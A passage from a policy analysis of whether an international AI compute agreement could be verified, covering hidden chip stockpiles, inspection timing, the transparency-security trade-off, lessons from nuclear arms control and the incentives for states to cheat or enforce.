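Powering the upper figure of 2.8 million H100s in secret would also be hard. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they would need about 3.6 gigawatts, though newer chips do more work per watt. That is only about 0.3 per cent of China's electricity use, so it would not show up in national statistics, but it is the output of several large power stations. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that even if developers spread training over several large sites, each would still be too big to keep secret. This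 is a good argument about companies, which have to buy land and power from others, but a weaker one about a government that owns the grid.

China may already have chips it could use in an undeclared data centre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, though many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres.

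### How much is too much

Whether 200,000 hidden chips would wreck an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the hidden chips can all work together.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 15 days |
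| 2.8 million | 12 minutes | 8 days |

Even under Plan A's optimistic figure, a secret project could break the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit within hours, so that treaty would need a far more complete search. With a limit of 10²⁷, investigators would have a few months to find 200,000 hidden chips, but only about two weeks to find 1.5 million.

Under Plan A, a secret project would have to overtake the monitored companies, which would keep improving their models with perhaps a hundred times as many chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. Plan A might therefore work for a while despite a hidden share of computing that would defeat a ban.

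Neither tolerance lasts, because training becomes more efficient. If the computation a forbidden model needs falls by two-thirds each year, the rate cited in the draft treaty, the site a state has to hide shrinks quickly:

| Years from now | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 megawatts |
| 1 | 33,000 | 43 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 3 | 3,700 | 5 megawatts |

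After one year, the site would be smaller than any site the Federation of American Scientists' study was designed for. After three years, it could fit in an ordinary office building. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, agreements of this kind become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that none assessed whether its measures would still work as the threshold shrinks. Six of the eight include satellites, which are among the first methods to become less useful as sites get smaller. Records of who bought each chip and tips from informants should stay useful for longer. Baker and colleagues think both could work even if a developer spread its chips over many fairly small clusters.

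The AI Futures Project proposes slowing the efficiency gains. Because new training methods leak to secret projects and chips do not, Plan A restricts research into better methods and lets the monitored companies grow mainly by adding chips. This would help only if a secret project could not rediscover the restricted methods. It would have a strong reason to try, and it would have AI systems that could do much of the research.

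### Reaching a suspected site in time

Once an informant or a satellite image has led inspectors to a building, a visit can settle some questions quickly. A data centre full of AI chips may look the same from outside as one that stores bank records, but an inspector inside can open a few servers within minutes and read the chips' identifiers. If the agreement bans AI chips outside declared sites, finding them there is enough to establish a violation, and the registry should show who had them last.

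The owner's best response would be to move the chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, perhaps 15 truckloads. If 50 pairs of technicians worked at once, and each pair took half an hour to disconnect and load each server, they would empty the building in 12.5 hours. Moving 100,000 chips would take them a little over five days.

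On those figures, the chemical convention's five days would let the owner clear out almost any site small enough to hide. With the IAEA's 24 hours' notice, inspectors would catch a site with 100,000 chips but not one with 10,000. With two hours' notice they would catch both, but the IAEA's two-hour rule applies only where its inspectors are already on the site.

Inspectors could make up for a delay by watching the exits, as the chemical convention provides. The accusing government could also watch the building by satellite before requesting the visit. Trucks leaving at night would not prove a violation, but investigators would know where to look next, as they did in 1991 after trucks carried away Iraq's calutrons. Chips moved out of the building could not run until they reached another one with enough power and cooling, so repeated visits could keep a secret project from getting much done.

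A visit is less useful after training has finished. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive small enough to carry in a pocket. Someone could already have taken the model away, even if inspectors might still find every chip in the building.

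## Whether states would admit inspectors and act on what they find

Inspectors can search a suspected data centre only if its government lets them in, and finding forbidden chips there achieves little unless other governments respond. The argument's fifth premise is that governments will admit inspectors and act on what they find. Governments have often refused inspections even when both sides wanted to limit a weapon, and not always because they planned to cheat.

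### Access helps a rival as well as an inspector

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer an agreement that leaves them about as secure for less money. Yet such agreements are unusual. The obvious explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is incomplete, because a state could calm the fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. They argue that even honest states have a reason to refuse:

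1. A state will sign an agreement only if it expects to detect cheating in time to respond.
2. If satellites and spies cannot give it that confidence, inspectors have to go inside.
3. Once inside, they also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as how well a base is defended.
4. A rival could use this knowledge in a war or an arms race, so the host limits what inspectors see.
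5. If the least access that would satisfy the rival is more than the host can safely give, there will be no agreement, even though both would have gained from one.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their mathematical model, if inspection reveals nothing of military value, the two sides can always find a deal, no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how small its stocks of war material had become. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France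 might then have stopped believing that Britain could help defend it against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction in a similar way. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Full access could have shown that Iraq had given up its weapons, but it might also have helped Saddam's enemies kill him. This explanation fits the late 1990s, when Iraq had little left to hide, better than 1991, when Iraqi officials were driving calutrons away from the inspectors.

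Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. It later proposed monitoring a single missile plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

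The trade-off should be mildest where civilian companies own the sites and the sites hold few other secrets. A chip packaging plant in Taiwan comes close to this, but a data centre that trains a company's newest model does not. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to be easier to watch from outside. So the United States might want more inspection than China does, as it once wanted more than the Soviet Union did.

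An international inspectorate could help by telling each government only whether the other was complying. But both governments would have to trust it, and China could point to the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq as a reason not to.

### Technologies that are hard to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell their military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. The first affects how closely inspectors must look, and the second affects how many unrelated secrets they will see.

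| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that could meet a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American officials said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to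 verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections a ban would need might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

Nuclear plants are also hard to classify from outside, but they are isolated from most other military activity, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

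Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and think efforts to control its military uses will face "insurmountable challenges". An AI system's purpose lies in code that its owner will not want to show, and the same methods will be used in many weapons and products. This is a strong argument against a rule that allows civilian AI but forbids military AI.

The difficulty of telling military from civilian goods matters less for a limit on the number of chips, because inspectors enforcing a cap on all AI chips would not need to know which were military. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their comparison. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The ban would have been easier to check, because nobody would have had to tell a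 lorry from an army transport, but it might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A cap on chips would be less drastic than a ban, but it would still restrict hospitals and software companies as well as the armies and AI developers it was meant to restrain.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States and Britain asked for seven.

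Both numbers had already changed. In a letter reproduced by The American Presidency Project, President Kennedy told Khrushchev that the United States had previously insisted on 12 to 20 inspections and had since suggested eight to ten. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean denied it, and an aide confirmed his account, but no interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" and suggested spreading a quota over several years. Their letter is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). A newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*,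 put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

Neither the three inspections a year in the Soviet offer nor the seven in the Western one was a technical threshold. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, they would have a 4 per cent chance of visiting its site under the Soviet offer and a 10 per cent chance under the Western one. If five were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one of the sites would be about 20 per cent and 42 per cent respectively. A supporter of the treaty could argue that even a 20 per cent chance would deter a government with a lot to lose, and an opponent could object that 42 per cent was less than an even chance. At the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the official view that seven inspections were necessary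 to rule out small secret tests, but argued that better instruments had made the demand look unwarranted.

The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the quota before the details, whereas the Western governments wanted to know how inspections would work before they fixed a number. He also thought more than three inspections would amount to spying. In July he withdrew his offer of three, so Western agreement to that number might not have saved the treaty. The governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspectors, and went on testing underground.

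In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects similar arguments over AI. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Engineers can estimate the chance of detection, but politicians decide whether it is high enough. An opponent could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

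### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. They could make the runs as large as they liked, because the purpose would be to avoid surprises. Even so, the difficulties of verifying this agreement could worsen one another:

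1. A government afraid of spying restricts the data it hands over.
2. With less data, its rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks need more data, which increases the fear of spying.

Better AI could speed up this cycle. Software that recognises a forbidden training run could also work out a company's research schedule from months of harmless-looking reports. It could estimate how much computing a country could use in a crisis by combining satellite images, job advertisements and power readings with reports on which chips were working. Governments would also have to consider what future software might find in the data they hand over today.

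According to an article in Lawfare, cryptographic methods could let the United States and China check each other without revealing their secrets. These methods are still immature for AI workloads. Daley adds that a cryptographic proof can limit what a particular message reveals, but a government must still decide how much remaining risk to accept and what to conclude from other intelligence.

Daley therefore wants inspection systems to be "filterable". The inspected government should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and testers should measure how much information the system leaks when someone combines many answers. Trusted experts from both sides should also test supposed ways of cheating and publish how likely each is to work, without giving instructions for cheating. That would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever a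 deal was close. Daley expects this to slow the cycle but not end it.

### What to borrow from nuclear arms control

Baker reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023 after studying three kinds of nuclear agreement. He expected that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. He said researchers would need to develop affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets. He also recommended that governments build an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal powers and precedents to fill the gaps quickly once they had the political will. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also argues that verification may be workable, but lists the security trade-off and the difficulty of proving a negative among the main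 challenges. An honest government would have to account for all its computing to show that it had trained no forbidden model, whereas its rival could prove a violation by finding a single forbidden training run.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to protect the negotiating process and keeps observing agreements long after its adversaries have stopped. If so, starting with a partial inspection system for AI could be risky, because officials might tolerate gaps in the system so as not to endanger it. Baker's proposal would be safer if the first agreement restricted little, as Daley's does, because a deceived government would then lose less.

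Other critics object to the nuclear comparison itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think domestic AI governance is more urgent than international frameworks.

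Panda has also criticised the analogy but thinks it is useful for verification. Panda and James McKeon advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and to avoid planning only for the worst case. They argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology to nuclear verification, and expect the same with AI. They propose an exchange between experts in the two fields.

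Scientists have worked on ways to verify treaties before the treaties were ready. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites. An international group of seismologists and other scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect tests, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later adopted many of their methods. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for work that takes that long and suggests shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

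The nuclear comparison is weakest in explaining why states would want limits at all. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If the first country to build much more capable AI could dominate all the others, as some people expect, the leading country might see no reason to accept parity.

### Military data centres

Governments would be most reluctant to admit inspectors to the data centres that run their intelligence and weapons work. The 2015 agreement with Iran suggests one option, which is to exclude such sites. It gave inspectors wide access to nuclear plants but provided no monitoring of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think Iran might have rejected an agreement that covered the bases, because the inspections could have helped the United States choose targets.

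An AI agreement could likewise let each country keep a fixed number of chips in military sites that inspectors never entered. Whether that is safe depends on the number of chips and on what the agreement forbids. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, an exempt site would need this long for a forbidden training run:

| Exempt H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
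|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.6 days | 12.7 years |
| 500,000 | 67 minutes | 46 days |

An exemption for 5,000 chips would therefore make the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations impossible to enforce, but would do little harm under a limit a thousand times higher. Armed forces might well ask to exempt far more than 5,000.

Inspectors could try to enforce the quota from outside. The chip registry would show how many chips each military site had received, and guards at the gate could check deliveries for any other chips, though chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. This would work only if few chips were missing from the registry, because inspectors could not enter the site to count the chips inside.

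Many data centres serve both military and civilian customers, so exempting every building that does some military work would create a huge loophole. A government could move its secret work into separate halls and open the rest to inspectors. But it would have to pay for the extra buildings and chips, and a rival could still learn something from a sudden increase in a military hall's power use.

### Declared sites as targets

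A declaration that lists a country's data centres, their power supplies and their cooling systems would help anyone planning to attack them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that if China were about to build superintelligence first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that China or Russia might do the same if the United States were ahead. Iran's experience since June 2025 will do little to reassure a government that fears its declarations could be used to plan attacks.

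Commercial satellites already photograph the largest sites, so their locations are not much of a secret. Inspections would reveal more about smaller sites, and about which transformer or cooling pump a large site could not run without. An agreement could keep some of these details from inspectors, much as managed access protects a chemical company's recipes. But inspectors would still need some sensitive information, including the building plan to look for hidden rooms and power readings to look for undeclared chips.

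Moving chips into a few monitored sites would make them easier to count and easier to destroy. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, Plan A would have each side keep its newest computers on territory that the other could reach, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing them. This might deter cheating without a court or a vote. But it could also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis if it thought it could destroy its rival's chips and save its own.

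### A leader that expects to stay ahead

Daley's warning agreement assumes that neither country is confident of keeping a lead. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, because the rival might then try harder to catch up or to stop it. The country behind would gain more from the warning. The National Institute for Public Policy makes this point about China, which it thinks would benefit from slowing everyone else while trying to speed up its own work.

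Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that, because racing and conflict are wasteful, the country behind could in principle offer the leading country enough, in trade or political concessions, to make restraint worthwhile. But the leading country would have to believe that the concessions would continue, and a government that expected to dominate the world would demand very large ones.

The leader's decision also depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose the race or lose control of its own AI. Suppose a government values permanent dominance at 100, a shared future under an agreement at 60, and either kind of loss at zero. Racing is the better choice only if it thinks its chance of winning and staying in control is above 60 per cent. A government that is confident of its lead but sees a 45 per cent chance of losing control should prefer the agreement. Evidence about whether developers can control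 advanced AI may therefore affect the leader's willingness to accept limits more than better inspection equipment does.

### Late detection and weak punishment

An inspection system has to produce a response before the violator benefits. As Daley points out, inspectors who discover a forbidden model after someone has trained and copied it learn of the violation too late to give warning. Daley wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance that increase with the severity of the offence, from extra inspections to the loss of access to the other country's market.

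Governments could have little time to stop a secret project. One with 200,000 H100s would take 116 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. If an informant came forward on day 40, governments would have 76 days to arrange a visit, agree on what the inspectors had found, and act. In 2020, Iran took about seven months just to let inspectors into two sites.

Coe and Vaynman's model makes it possible to work out how weak penalties undermine good inspections. Leaving aside how much a government discounts future benefits, a state will keep an agreement if

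(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where τ is the chance that others catch a year of cheating, λ is the chance that a year of cheating succeeds, S is what the cheat loses when others find out, G is what success is worth, and k is what a year of cheating costs. (The model assumes that others also find out once cheating has succeeded, so λ appears on both sides.) Suppose that λ is 10 per cent and k is 1. Inspectors would then need at least these chances of catching a cheat each year:

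| Loss when others find out (S) | If success is worth 50 | If success is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 39% |
| 10 | 33% | 89% |
| 5 | 78% | No inspection is good enough |

The units are arbitrary, but in general, even inspectors who catch every violation cannot deter a state that would gain a lot from violating and lose little from being caught.

It is not obvious who would punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement. Both can veto UN Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not order sanctions against either. Each would have to punish the other directly, by cutting trade, restricting chips or leaving the agreement. The record with Russia suggests this can be slow. The United States noticed worrying activity around the 9M729 missile in 2008, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019. But Washington and Moscow settled the dispute over X-raying railcars at Votkinsk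 within a month, when the inspectors had a specific missile to check and both governments still wanted the treaty.

A country that kept to an AI agreement might respond to cheating faster than it could to a hidden missile programme. If it had kept its chips running on permitted work, it could switch them to the forbidden research within days. That threat could deter violations, although the same chips would make it easier for either side to break the agreement. The threat would be of little use once the cheat had gained a lead that computing power alone could not overcome.

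Leaders may also find reasons not to act. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that officials still have to decide whether a mismatch is a clerical error or a secret project, and may prefer the less troublesome explanation. An agreement could reduce their discretion by fixing some responses in advance. For example, if a country could not explain a shortage of more than 1,000 chips within 30 days, its imports of new chips could stop automatically. Governments might resist this because it could punish an honest mistake.

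### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to inspect anything. The incident channel they announced in September and their presidents' November statement on military decisions are closer to what Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies in the dead zone, which is to regulate how states behave instead of what they possess. The drawback is that others can respond only after a state has misbehaved.

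Uppsala University (2026) calculates that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight. Some of the best-known agreements with oversight have broken down. Besides the INF Treaty and New START, these include the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

The American and Chinese governments each published an AI plan in July 2025. The American plan focused on winning an AI race and the Chinese plan called for global cooperation, but neither proposed that the two countries inspect each other's data centres. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks both plans wrongly treated AI as a weapon that states can count and cap.

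Leaders outside the US and Chinese governments have been more willing to suggest an international inspectorate. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also pointed to the agency as a model. But the IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have nuclear weapons, admit its inspectors only to civilian plants that they have volunteered. An AI agency with the same rules would have its weakest inspection rights in the United States and China, where inspections matter most.

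Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for AI companies to "pace" the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can delay training without a treaty, but a Chinese competitor has no inspector to confirm the delay and no obligation to do the same.

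A change of leadership could make inspection more acceptable. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval sometimes makes arms control possible, because it leaves a state's rivals unsure whether it will behave as it did before. Rivals that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. The Soviet Union dropped its long opposition to on-site inspection after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and signed the INF Treaty less than three years later. If a similar opportunity arose over AI, governments would be better able to use it if they had already tested their inspection methods, because it might pass before they could develop them.
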